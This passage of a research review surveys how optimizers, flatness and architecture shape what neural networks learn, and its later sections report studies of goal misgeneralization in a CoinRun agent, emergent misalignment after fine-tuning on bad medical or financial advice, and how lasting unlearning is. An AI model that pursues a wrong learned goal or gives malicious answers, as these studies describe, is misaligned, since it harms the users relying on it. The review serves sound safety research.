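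Their theory explains why SGD would drift toward flat solutions here without added label noise. Even at the lowest achievable loss, a language model can't predict each word with certainty, so its gradients remain noisy. If its probabilities are correct, the covariance of that noise equals the Hessian. For example, suppose a model with one weight $\theta$ predicts a coin toss, giving heads a probability of $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The gradient is $p-1$ after heads and $p$ after tails. When $p$ is correct, the gradient's variance is $p(1-p)$, which is also the second derivative of the loss. Because the noise covariance equals the Hessian, the noise is strongest in the sharpest directions, and SGD slowly reduces the Hessian's trace, as it does under label noise.

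They also give a case where the flattest solution is provably the useful one. The model sees strings with equal numbers of left and right brackets, with one bracket hidden. It can identify the hidden bracket with zero loss either by counting, which takes two hidden units, or by combining many random features that partly cancel one another. The cancellation makes the second solution sharper, and the flattest solution uses counting. Given $n$ examples of a new task that requires counting, a model built on the flattest solution's features solves the task exactly with probability at least $1-2^{-n}$.

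This is good evidence that models with equal loss can differ in important ways, but it is weaker evidence about optimizers. The theorem is about SGD, while the experiments used AdamW, which may reduce a different kind of sharpness, according to Li and colleagues' analysis of Adam. The altered model was trained with a different objective but the same update rule. The trace also changes under rescaling, so it might have tracked a property of the training procedure that improved the representations for another reason.

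Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, come closer to isolating the update rule. They replaced the square root in Adam's denominator with a variable power:

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{m}{(v+\epsilon)^p}$$

Setting $p=0$ gives SGD with momentum, and $p=1/2$ gives essentially Adam. Suppose two weights have steady gradients of 1 and 0.01. The first moves 100 times as far as the second at $p=0$, 10 times as far at $p=1/4$ and equally far at $p=1/2$. In controlled tasks, comparing networks at the same training loss removed most differences due to the learning rate, but $p$ still changed how training divided its updates among the input features. On the CIFAR-100 photographs, a larger $p$ reduced the loss on most examples but could increase it on the hardest ones, and it changed which examples were hardest. The strength of Adam's rescaling can therefore affect which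 cases a network gets wrong, and a single curvature number wouldn't reveal this.

Studies of flatness need a similar control for the learning rate, which affects both curvature and performance. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes comparing the Hessian traces of fine-tuned language models only within groups that share a learning rate and batch size. By its criterion, flatness fails as a predictor if the trace doesn't help rank models with equal loss.

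### Sharper networks that generalize better

In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams and colleagues tested whether measures that withstand layer rescaling restore the link between flatness and generalization. They trained image classifiers with and without three common aids to generalization. One was weight decay. Another was data augmentation, which randomly rotates and crops the training images. The third was sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which moves the weights a short distance uphill, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. Each setup used the same ten starting points and data orders. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 the averages were:

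| Training | Test accuracy | Generalization gap (points) | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness (higher is sharper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.0% | 28.1 | 0.032 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 27.9 | 0.065 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 20.6 | 0.107 | 75 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 10.4 | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 6.9 | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The flattest networks generalized worst, and the sharpest were also better calibrated and better at classifying corrupted images. Researchers designed SAM to find flat minima, but it usually increased sharpness in these experiments. Sharper networks were not always more accurate. Weight decay increased sharpness without improving accuracy, and on the larger TinyImageNet dataset, SAM alone gave slightly flatter and more accurate networks.

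An experiment on a simpler task helps explain how a sharp network can generalize well. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained networks to separate points on an inner circle from points on an outer one. Randomizing some labels made the solutions sharper and generally less accurate, which fits the traditional view that sharpness indicates memorization. Moving the circles closer together also made the solutions sharper, but every network still classified all the test points correctly. A narrower gap requires a more precisely placed boundary. The researchers conclude that sharpness reflects how tightly the data constrain the learned function, so it can be a sign of either memorization or a demanding task.

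Part of the difference in sharpness between the image networks may instead reflect how confident training had made them. In classification, curvature falls as a network becomes more confident in its training answers. For two classes, the relevant factor is $p(1-p)$, which is about 290 times smaller at 99.99% confidence than at 97%. The plain networks fitted nearly all their training images, while those trained with augmentation and SAM got about 2% wrong. The comparison used equal training budgets, not equal training loss, so it can't separate this effect from a difference in the function's complexity.

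Even so, the results show that an invariant measure of flatness doesn't necessarily predict generalization well. Across 240 networks with different settings, flatter solutions had smaller generalization gaps when training used none of the three aids, but not when it used augmentation and SAM. A trend within one training method can vanish or reverse when we combine several. The only optimizer change in these experiments was SAM, but Čović and colleagues found the same problem when they varied the optimizer.

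### Flatness and forgetting in language models

For language models, recent evidence links flatness more clearly to how well a model keeps its abilities when its weights change. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the usual quadratic approximation of the loss. Under this approximation, if fine-tuning moves two models the same small distance, the one with a fifth of the curvature in the direction of movement should forget a fifth as much.

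They pretrained models of 20 to 150 million weights on up to 192 billion tokens, with AdamW alone and with SAM added. They then fine-tuned each model with many different settings, to compare how much two models had forgotten after learning a new task equally well. When models with 60 million weights learned computer code, the pretraining loss rose by about 0.5 for the AdamW model and 0.1 for the SAM model. Before fine-tuning, the SAM models had similar or worse pretraining loss than the AdamW models, so SAM's advantage did not come from better base models.

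SAM reduced forgetting even when Watts and colleagues compared base models with equal pretraining loss. They made this comparison to test whether SAM helped merely by slowing training, since heavily trained models tend to forget more. On three of the five fine-tuning datasets, AdamW models became more fragile once their pretraining loss fell to around 3.43, while SAM models continued to improve.

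Ordinary training settings had similar effects. Raising the peak learning rate reduced forgetting, even past the point where it began to harm the base model. Shortening the learning-rate decay also reduced forgetting. Decaying over the last 5% of training gave the least forgetting, while decaying over the last 20% gave the lowest pretraining loss. Čović and colleagues also studied learning-rate schedules, but in small image classifiers.

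The benefit also appeared in a larger model. Watts and colleagues took OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 50 billion with SAM. Compared with the standard recipe, this reduced forgetting after fine-tuning on mathematics by 31% and the damage from rounding the weights to 4 bits by 40%.

Sensitivity to parameterization is less of a problem here than for predicting test accuracy. The networks $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$ compute the same function, but if we add 0.1 to every weight, the first outputs 1.21 and the second 2.02. Fine-tuning and rounding act on the weights themselves, so how a model stores a function affects how much they change it.

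The direction of movement also matters, and it depends on the fine-tuning optimizer. In their GPT-2 study, Liu and colleagues found that models forget less when fine-tuning uses the same optimizer as pretraining. They link this to the different structures that AdamW and Muon give to weights and activations. A developer who pretrains with Muon and fine-tunes with AdamW might therefore lose more of the model's earlier abilities, and the curvature averaged over all directions wouldn't show it. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, however, the apparent advantage of keeping the same optimizer came from the learning rates.

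## How much comes from the optimizer and how much from the architecture

Most experiments so far compare optimizers with one another, so they can't show how much the optimizer matters relative to the architecture. Some researchers think the optimizer's influence is secondary. They argue that the architecture makes a few functions vastly more probable than the rest before training starts, and that any reasonable optimizer finds one of those few. Others argue that the optimizer limits which functions training can reach.

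### Why random weights favor simple functions

The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes with those weights. Many settings map to some functions and few to others. If we draw the weights at random, the probability $P(f)$ of getting a function $f$ is the share of weight space that maps to $f$.

Even a single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, is more likely to compute some functions than others when its weights are random. Suppose it outputs 1 when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and we draw both weights independently from a bell curve centered on zero. Both weights are negative with probability 1/4, in which case the unit always outputs 0. Both are positive with probability 1/4, in which case it computes "$x_1$ or $x_2$". Four other functions, such as "$x_1$ but not $x_2$", have a probability of 1/8 each. The unit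 can't compute the remaining ten of the sixteen possible functions.

Spare units in a larger network also increase the number of ways to compute a simple function. If four hidden units are enough to compute a function, a network with 64 can compute it in a huge number of ways, because the weights of the other 60 matter little as long as those units stay inactive or cancel out. A function that needs all 64 units leaves much less freedom in the weights.

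Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, argue that a general bound applies to this map:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

Here $K(f)$ approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of $f$, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the architecture but not on $f$. If $a=1$, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have. The idea is that anyone who knows the architecture can list its functions from most to least probable. A function with probability $p$ comes no later than position $1/p$, so its position takes at most about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits to write down. Every probable function therefore has a short description. But the bound is only an upper limit, and it would also hold for a map that gave every function the same probability.

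Valle Pérez and colleagues tested whether real networks are biased by drawing up to ten billion random weight settings for a network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs. Such a network has $2^{128}$ possible functions, and the $r$-th most common had a probability of about $1/(88.7\,r)$. If that pattern holds for all of them, the most common function has a probability of 1.1% and the rarest about $3\times10^{-41}$, although the sample directly covers only the top ten or so of these 39 orders of magnitude. The common functions were simple in that a compression program could shorten their lists of 128 outputs, and most also had short Boolean formulas. The bias helps only when the target is simple too, and the trained network generalized worse as the target became more complex.

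Valle Pérez and colleagues also derived a guarantee about test error. Let $P(U)$ be the probability that random weights fit all $m$ training examples. If a learner chooses among the functions that fit in proportion to $P(f)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its average error $\epsilon$ satisfies

$$-\ln(1-\epsilon) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(U)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}$$

With 10,000 examples, $\delta = 0.05$ and $P(U) = 10^{-434}$, the error is at most about 9.6%. If there are two classes and random weights match each label only by chance, $P(U) = 2^{-10000}$ and the bound rises to about 50%, no better than guessing. Applying the guarantee to a trained network requires assuming that SGD chooses among the functions that fit the data roughly as random sampling of weights would.

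### Counting the functions that SGD finds

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested that assumption. Their main experiment worked as follows:

1. They took 10,000 training images of digits, labeled odd or even, and 100 test images. Two networks counted as the same function if they labeled all 100 test images alike, so there were $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible functions.
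2. They trained a million networks with SGD from random starting weights, stopping each one when it classified every training image correctly. How often a function appeared gave an estimate of its probability under SGD.
3. They estimated the probability of each function under Bayesian sampling, which means drawing random weights and keeping only those that fit the training images. Doing this directly would take far too long, so they used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches random networks of infinite width.

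The average function had a probability of about $10^{-30}$. For the most common functions, the SGD and Bayesian probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under each method. Functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the Bayesian probability. Average test error was 1.88% with SGD and 1.61% with Bayesian sampling.

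The two probabilities also correlated well for Adam and three related optimizers, for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and for a recurrent network on film reviews. They matched less closely with cross-entropy loss, for which the Bayesian probability required a further approximation.

Mingard and colleagues offer an informal explanation for why SGD resembles Bayesian sampling. If the volumes of weight space that belong to different functions vary by many orders of magnitude, the sets of starting points from which SGD reaches those functions should vary in size roughly with those volumes. The resemblance should then weaken when the volumes are more alike. To test this, they gave 20% of the training images random labels, which makes the Bayesian probabilities more even. The functions that both methods found still had 99.3% of the Bayesian probability, but only 24.3% of the probability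 under training. Test error was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for Bayesian sampling. So SGD resembles a Bayesian sampler much more closely when the data and the architecture together strongly favor a few functions.

The effects that Mingard and colleagues call second-order are small only on this enormous scale. With Adam and cross-entropy loss, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased test error from 1.13% to 2.67%, and quadrupling the learning rate then lowered it to 2.14%. Adam and Adagrad found functions with very similar probabilities, as did RMSProp and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably from each other. Adam with batches of 32 closely resembled RMSProp with batches of 128, so changing the optimizer had about the same kind of effect as changing the batch size.

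The method requires very small test sets, because doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of networks needed. Errors on different images were nearly independent, so a function's probability on a larger test set is roughly the product of its probabilities on smaller ones. A tenfold discrepancy on 100 images could become a hundredfold discrepancy on 200, if the optimizer shifts the probability in the same direction on both halves. The Bayesian differences between functions would grow at the same pace, so the optimizer's share would remain small. All the test images came from the same source as the training images. The method treats two functions that agree on 100 ordinary digits as one, even if they would behave differently on unusual inputs.

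### Networks trained by guessing

If generalization comes mostly from the architecture, networks should generalize even when trained without gradient descent. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) reports training an image network with 11 gradient methods and two methods that don't follow gradients. The networks from all 13 methods generalized far better than a linear model, though some did better than others.

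*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) uses a method called guess-and-check, which draws every weight uniformly between $-1$ and $1$, tests whether the network fits the training examples, and starts again if it doesn't. The experiments used a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights to distinguish two classes of images, with 2 to 32 training examples. Fitting 32 examples by guessing each label at random would take about four billion attempts on average, which explains why the training sets were so small. The same network could fit the training examples while misclassifying all 10,000 test images, so the architecture didn't rule out bad solutions.

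Guess-and-check reached test accuracy similar to SGD's on both handwritten digits and photographs, but only when the networks compared had about the same loss, measured after rescaling each layer's weights to a standard size. Without that condition SGD did much better, because most networks that guess-and-check found had a higher loss. Lower loss went with better test accuracy even among networks that classified every training example correctly. SGD's main contribution in these experiments was therefore to reach low-loss regions that random guessing rarely hits. On larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues used two search methods that improve the weights by trial and error. These also generalized about as well as SGD, but they search locally, so they don't directly test whether volume alone is enough.

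Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that guessing can work in much larger networks. They consider a ReLU network of width $W$ and depth $D$ whose weights are drawn uniformly from all those that fit $n$ training examples, within fixed limits. If a smaller network of width $w$ and depth $d$ can closely approximate the true function, the probability of a wrong answer on a new input is at most about

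$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n}$$

up to constants and logarithms. The proof makes the earlier point about spare units precise, by showing that a small network corresponds to an enormous volume of large ones that behave almost identically. Earlier proofs of this kind had mostly required weights restricted to a finite list of values.

Suppose the small network has width 10 and depth 3 and the large one has width 1,000 and depth 10. The product is 300,000, so the bound falls to about 10% at three million examples, while the large network has about nine million weights. The bound weakens as the large network gets wider or when some training labels are wrong. It doesn't measure how closely SGD or Adam resembles random choice.

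### SGD as an almost Bayesian sampler

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to derive the resemblance from the dynamics of SGD. They treat the weights late in training as a particle diffusing through a porous material, where the pores are regions of low loss. The local learning coefficient $\lambda$ describes how the volume of those regions shrinks with the tolerance. A second number, the spectral dimension $d_s$, describes how quickly SGD spreads through them. The distance traveled after time $t$ grows as

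$$R(t) \sim t^{\,d_s/(2\lambda)}$$

If $\lambda = d_s$, this is ordinary diffusion, and going twice as far takes four times as long. If $\lambda = 2d_s$, it takes sixteen times as long.

They then solve for the distribution of weights that SGD settles into within a region where $\lambda$ is constant. With the friction constant in their equation set to 1, it is

$$p_s(\theta) \propto e^{-L(\theta)/D_\xi}$$

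where $D_\xi$ is a diffusion coefficient that depends on $\lambda$ and $d_s$. The Bayesian posterior contains the factor $e^{-nL(\theta)}$ instead, so SGD's distribution is a tempered version of it. For example, if $nD_\xi = 2$, a weight setting that the data make $10^{10}$ times as likely as another under the posterior is only $10^5$ times as likely under SGD. The amount of tempering depends on how accessible the region is, and SGD can neglect a region with a high posterior probability if it is hard to reach.

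This only partly fills a gap in the free-energy argument, which left out the update rule. Hennick and De Baerdemacker assume large batches, very long runs and a diffusion coefficient that is the same in every direction. The formula compares weight settings within one region, so it doesn't give the relative odds of two separate solutions. It also covers only plain SGD, and Adam and Muon might spread through the same regions differently.

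### Functions that training can reach

The opposing view starts from a distinction between the functions a network can represent and the functions training can find. According to Pascanu and colleagues, the architecture determines the first set, and the optimizer, the data and the rest of the training procedure narrow it to the second. Their example is recurrent networks, which can in principle carry out any computation. Their gradients often shrink toward zero over long sequences, so there may be computations they can represent but that no gradient method would find from a normal starting point.

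They also dispute the usual explanation of why larger networks generalize better, arguing that larger networks have more minima close to the starting weights and that gradient descent finds them because it searches locally. If so, larger networks shouldn't generalize better under a method that doesn't search locally. But Chiang and colleagues found that wider networks also did better under guess-and-check, which is evidence against this explanation, at least for tiny training sets.

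Their strongest argument concerns the boundary between optimizer and architecture. Suppose we store each positive weight $\theta$ as $\theta = \phi^2$ and train $\phi$ by gradient descent with tiny steps. Then

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = 2\phi\,\frac{d\phi}{dt} = -4\phi^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta} = -4\theta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}$$

We would get the same path if we left the network unchanged and used an optimizer that multiplies each gradient by $4\theta$. Both versions move small weights slowly and tend toward sparse solutions. We could attribute this tendency to the architecture in the first version and to the optimizer in the second, so there is no unique way to divide the inductive bias between them. Pascanu and colleagues concede that a developer could often get the effect of a new optimizer by rewriting the model instead. But with a large pretrained model, only the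 optimizer is still easy to change.

Natural gradient descent is an extreme case because it removes much of the influence of how a model is parameterized. Mingard and colleagues tested SGD and close relatives that rescale each weight separately, but not Shampoo or Muon.

### Forecasters with the same error

Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) provide the best-controlled evidence for the opposing view in *Same Error, Different Function*. They trained networks to predict how much a stock's price will fluctuate the next day, given the past 100 days. They used four architectures (a fully connected network, a convolutional network, a recurrent network called an LSTM, and a transformer) and three optimizers (SGD, Adam and Muon), with 13 random seeds for each of the twelve combinations. The test set had 564,795 observations of S&P 500 stocks.

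The task is noisy, and simple linear formulas did about as well as the networks. After correction for multiple tests, only 7 of the 66 pairs of combinations differed significantly in average error. To find out whether the networks also made the same predictions, Cortesi and colleagues compared the root-mean-square distance between two networks' forecasts with the distance between repeated runs of one optimizer. With 13 independent seeds, the results were mixed, and under the stricter comparison the distance between optimizers clearly exceeded both optimizers' run-to-run variation in only 4 of 12 cases.

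They then trained each architecture from three sets of starting weights, giving every optimizer the same weights and the same batches in the same order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, switching the optimizer moved the predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times as far as changing the starting weights did. The exception was the comparison of Adam with Muon on the transformer. The table shows five of the comparisons. The typical forecast error was 0.627 in the same units.

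| Comparison | Difference in error | Distance between optimizers | Distance between starting weights | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, SGD and Adam | 0.00002 | 0.059 | 0.018 | 3.34 |
| Fully connected, Adam and Muon | 0.00153 | 0.055 | 0.007 | 7.77 |
| LSTM, Adam and Muon | 0.00352 | 0.082 | 0.062 | 1.31 |
| Transformer, SGD and Adam | 0.00047 | 0.053 | 0.031 | 1.72 |
| Transformer, Adam and Muon | 0.00025 | 0.032 | 0.031 | 1.01 |

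The largest ratio, for the fully connected network with Adam and Muon, was higher in the matched experiment than in the 13-seed one because repeated runs were much more alike. This was probably due in large part to their shared data order. The distance between optimizers was almost the same in the matched experiment (0.055) as in the 13-seed one (0.054), so the higher ratio does not show a larger difference between Adam and Muon.

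The matched runs had similar test error but different training loss. The fully connected network trained with SGD fitted its training data about 2% better than the one trained with Adam. The transformers trained with Adam and Muon had the smallest training-loss gap of all twelve pairs, and they were also the exception. But training loss can't be the whole explanation, because the transformers trained with SGD and Muon were nearly as close in loss and still had a ratio of 1.56. Learning rate, weight decay and sometimes training length also differed between optimizers, so the experiment compares whole configurations, not update rules alone.

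Another of their experiments suggests how much the learning rate could contribute. They continued training one fully connected SGD network for 20 more epochs, once with the learning rate cut tenfold and once without the cut. The two versions ended 0.055 apart, almost as far apart as the networks trained with SGD and Adam.

The disagreements affected how much a simulated portfolio traded. Cortesi and colleagues used the forecasts to sort stocks into five groups each day and simulated holding the group with the highest predicted volatility. Two fully connected networks gave nearly the same return relative to risk (0.420 and 0.411), but one replaced 16.3% of its holdings each day and the other 10.5%. Real trading costs would make the first more expensive to follow. The simulation included years that the networks had trained on, so it illustrates a difference in behavior but doesn't test profitability.

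### When a small influence decides the outcome

Cortesi's networks still made similar forecasts. The correlation between any two networks' errors was at least 0.986, and the largest squared distance between forecasts was about 3% of the squared forecast error. By Mingard and colleagues' standards, this could well count as a second-order effect. The two studies differ mainly in that Mingard and colleagues compare the optimizer's effect with the whole range of functions that fit the training data, most of which are terrible, while Cortesi and colleagues compare it with the differences among networks that are about equally good.

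Suppose functions A and B both fit the training data, and the architecture makes A more probable than B by some ratio. Suppose also that switching optimizers multiplies the odds of B over A by ten, which is about the size of the discrepancy Mingard and colleagues observed.

| A's advantage from the architecture | Odds of A after the switch | Share of runs ending at A, before and after |
|---|---|---|
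| $10^{10}$ to 1 | $10^9$ to 1 | Almost 100% in both cases |
| 3 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 | 75%, then 23% |

In the first row, B could be a function that memorizes the training images and fails on everything else. No realistic change of optimizer would make B likely, which is why networks generalize reasonably well with almost any optimizer. In the second row, the same factor of ten reverses which of A and B is more likely. If they make equally many errors on ordinary test data, average accuracy doesn't change. The difference shows only on inputs where A and B disagree, which may be rare or absent in the test set.

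Noisy or incomplete data make close ratios more likely, because more functions fit the data about equally well. This agrees with both studies. The match between SGD and Bayesian sampling broke down when Mingard and colleagues randomized some labels, and stock volatility is a naturally noisy target.

Evidence that the architecture explains most of generalization doesn't settle which of two particular functions training is more likely to select. For that we need the ratio of their probabilities, which a general tendency toward simplicity predicts only roughly. A difference of 33 bits in description length would correspond to a ratio of about $10^{10}$ if $a=1$ and both functions were as probable as the bound allows. The optimizer, batch size or learning rate could easily outweigh a difference of one or two bits.

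### What is missing for large language models

Nobody has measured such ratios for a large language model. Mingard and colleagues' method needs at least ten thousand complete training runs, and random guessing would never find weights that predict text well. Their Gaussian process describes very wide networks with random weights. It was accurate for small classifiers that fit their data perfectly, but language models never fit their data perfectly. Language models also produce long texts, so researchers would first need to decide when two models count as the same function. Estimates of the local learning coefficient are the nearest substitute at this scale, but they have the problems described earlier.

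Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, so the relevant volumes of parameter space are those near the pretrained model. The pretraining optimizer helped determine where that model ended up, so the architecture's bias over random weights may be a poor guide to what fine-tuning selects.

Cortesi and colleagues' matched design would be easier to apply to language models. Researchers would pretrain models with AdamW and Muon from the same starting weights and on the same batches, stop at equal training loss, and check whether the two optimizers' models disagree more than repeated runs of each optimizer do. The closest result so far is the exception in the same study, where transformers trained with Adam and Muon differed no more than two runs of one optimizer. Many developers of open models have switched from Adam to Muon, so this result is mildly reassuring. But it comes from three starting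 points and a small model that takes 100 numbers as input, and it covers only inputs like those in the test set.

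## Experiments on models that learn unintended goals or behaviour

Researchers have mostly used reinforcement learning to test whether training can select between goals. In reinforcement learning, a network called the agent acts in an environment, and training reinforces behaviour that earns reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward on every level.

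When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged enemies and reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

### Which goal the agent learned

An agent may take a wrong turn because it is incompetent rather than because it has learned the wrong goal, so Langosco and colleagues propose a test to distinguish the two. The test compares the explanation that the agent pursues some reward with the explanation that it follows a fixed table of reactions to what it sees. The goal has misgeneralized if the agent earns little reward but its path is more probable under the first explanation. They tried the test on artificial paths through a small grid. A path to the target's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed,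 while a path that mostly wandered at random had 0.07. The test takes too much computation for a game like CoinRun, so the evidence there is the agent's behavior itself.

Even a single run can produce two different goals, one in the agent's actor, which chooses moves, and one in its critic, which predicts future reward. The two share most of their layers. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was there, so it had learned to value the wall. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor walked through it all 114 times it got there, so it had learned to move right.

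A little extra data can sometimes separate the intended goal from the unintended one. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. However, in a maze game where the agent had to find cheese in the top right corner, it kept heading for the corner unless the cheese's position varied across a fairly large region during training. Inductive bias can therefore matter even when the training reward slightly favors the intended goal.

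Langosco and colleagues used Adam in every experiment. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun result and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough to correct the goal. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent didn't seek out the randomly placed coin and got it in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. A literature search found no replication that compared optimizers, although each original run took only about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

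Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that a CoinRun agent doesn't represent the coin internally. The optimizer affects which of two predictive features an image classifier uses, so it might also affect whether an agent learns about the coin.

### Why bad medical advice makes a model broadly misaligned

Language models show a related effect called emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow area, such as insecure code, a model may give malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning can also cause emergent misalignment.

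In *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, Turner, Soligo, Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated why a model trained on bad medical advice doesn't learn only to give bad medical advice. They trained a model whose bad behaviour was limited to medicine, to compare with the usual model, whose bad behaviour extends to other topics. Mixing in good advice on other topics didn't produce this limited behaviour, so they added a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how much two models' predicted probabilities differ. The penalty kept the model's answers on non-medical topics close to those of the original chat model.

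| Training | Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 examples of bad medical advice | about 60% | about 40% |
| The same, diluted 1:12 with good advice on other topics | under 5% | 0% |
| The same, with a strong KL penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

With a weaker penalty, some models looked narrow but showed broad misalignment when the team scaled up what they had learned. The team therefore compared only models that showed no broad misalignment when scaled up in this way.

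Both kinds of model used the same small additions to one layer. One was a steering vector, a single list of numbers added to the layer's activations. The others were LoRA adapters, which leave the original weights fixed and add the product of two thin matrices, here of rank 1 or 32. The team made three comparisons:

1. For efficiency, they multiplied each trained addition by a range of factors and recorded the training loss at each size. The broad solution usually needed a smaller size to reach its lowest loss, and that loss was always lower than the narrow solution's best.
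2. For stability, they replaced the trained weights $x$ with $\sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}\,x + \epsilon y$, where $y$ is noise perpendicular to $x$. At $\epsilon = 0.6$, for example, this keeps 80% of $x$. The narrow solution's loss rose faster in every setup.
3. They removed the KL penalty from the narrow models and continued training. The models became broadly misaligned.

The stability test measures the flatness of two solutions that differ in disposition. If the noise $y$ is as long as the weights $x$, it grows with them, so multiplying one of a LoRA adapter's two matrices by a constant and dividing the other by the same constant doesn't change the result.

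But the third comparison shows that flatness may not decide the outcome. Ordinary training moves away from the narrow solution, so it isn't a minimum of the ordinary loss. The broad solution also fits the medical data better. In the free-energy formula, lowering the loss by 0.01 on each of 6,000 examples multiplies a solution's odds by $e^{60}$, or about $10^{26}$. Any optimizer that keeps lowering the loss would tend to leave the narrow solution.

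In the discussion under the post, a member of the team suggests a hypothesis for why a broadly misaligned model is better at giving bad medical advice than a narrowly misaligned one. The narrow model may have to classify each question as medical or not, and its loss is high when it gets this wrong. Suppose the broad model always gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.105. If the narrow model gives a question about jaw pain only a 10% chance of being medical, it gives the harmful answer a probability of about 0.09. Its loss is then 2.4, about 23 times the broad model's.

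### Four optimizers and emergent misalignment

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) varied the learning-rate schedule to look for less harmful solutions when training a 32-billion-weight model on risky financial advice. The post doesn't compare optimizers. It looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. The largest difference in alignment score between such runs was 16 to 17 points out of 100 with 24 test questions, but about 4 points or less with 200 or more questions. Varying the schedule apparently led to no real alternative solution, and misalignment mostly tracked the training loss.

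Changing the update rule had a much larger effect. In a 2026 post on work with Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney, a researcher who writes as Jason describes fine-tuning Qwen3 models of four sizes on four harmful datasets, with four optimizers and two batch sizes. The optimizers were SGD, Adam, Muon and Lion, which updates weights using only the sign of an averaged gradient. The rate of misaligned answers varied sevenfold between optimizers, with Muon preserving alignment best and Lion damaging it most. The optimizers still differed substantially at the same training loss, whereas learning rate and batch size seemed to matter only through their effect on the loss, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues.

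The team traced part of the effect to the singular values of the LoRA adapters. Adam and Lion concentrated the change in a few directions, while Muon spread it almost evenly. To test whether this mattered, they added a penalty that favored more even singular values. Models trained with Adam and Lion became substantially better aligned with almost no increase in training loss, and with Adam the penalty eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code. This intervention is better evidence that the spread of singular values affects alignment than the correlation alone.

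A made-up example shows how the optimizer could reverse whether a broad or a narrow solution is preferred. Suppose the broad solution needs a weight change with a single singular value of 4, and the narrow one needs a change with nine singular values of 2. The broad change is smaller by ordinary length (4 against 6), but the narrow change is smaller by largest singular value (2 against 4), the measure associated with Muon. However, Turner's team trained a narrow model with a rank-1 adapter, so narrow solutions don't always need more directions.

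Other results don't fit the explanation. Lion with the penalty remained much more misaligned than Muon. SGD had the most concentrated singular values, yet the penalty made its models worse. The SGD runs had much higher training loss and better alignment than the others, which makes them hard to compare. The team mostly used default settings and tested only supervised fine-tuning.

This is the most direct evidence so far that the update rule can change safety-relevant behavior on new inputs at equal training loss. It doesn't show that the models had different goals, because the experiments only score answers to questions. The scores can also be sensitive to the test's design. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that lengthening the prompts in the standard test substantially changed the measured misalignment.

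Muon's advantage here may come from the same tendency that made it memorize pairings in the routing task. If so, the tendency that limits generalization from bad medical advice might also make it harder for a model to generalize from examples of good behavior, which developers want it to do. Nobody seems to have tested this.

The result may also depend on LoRA. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) found that fully fine-tuning an Adam-pretrained model with Muon disrupts its pretrained knowledge, and that LoRA reduces the problem by limiting the updates. Full fine-tuning with Muon could therefore weaken earlier safety training even if training a LoRA adapter with Muon does not.

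### How long unlearning lasts

Unlearning means training a model to lose particular knowledge, such as the text of a book or dangerous facts about biology, while keeping its other abilities. The removed knowledge often returns after a little more training or quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (Lang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the optimizer affects how well the removal lasts.

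They compared Adam with Sophia, which also uses curvature, with versions that keep only the sign of each update, and with a zeroth-order method, which never computes a gradient. It moves the weights a small distance $\mu$ in a random direction $u$ and then in the opposite direction, and compares the losses:

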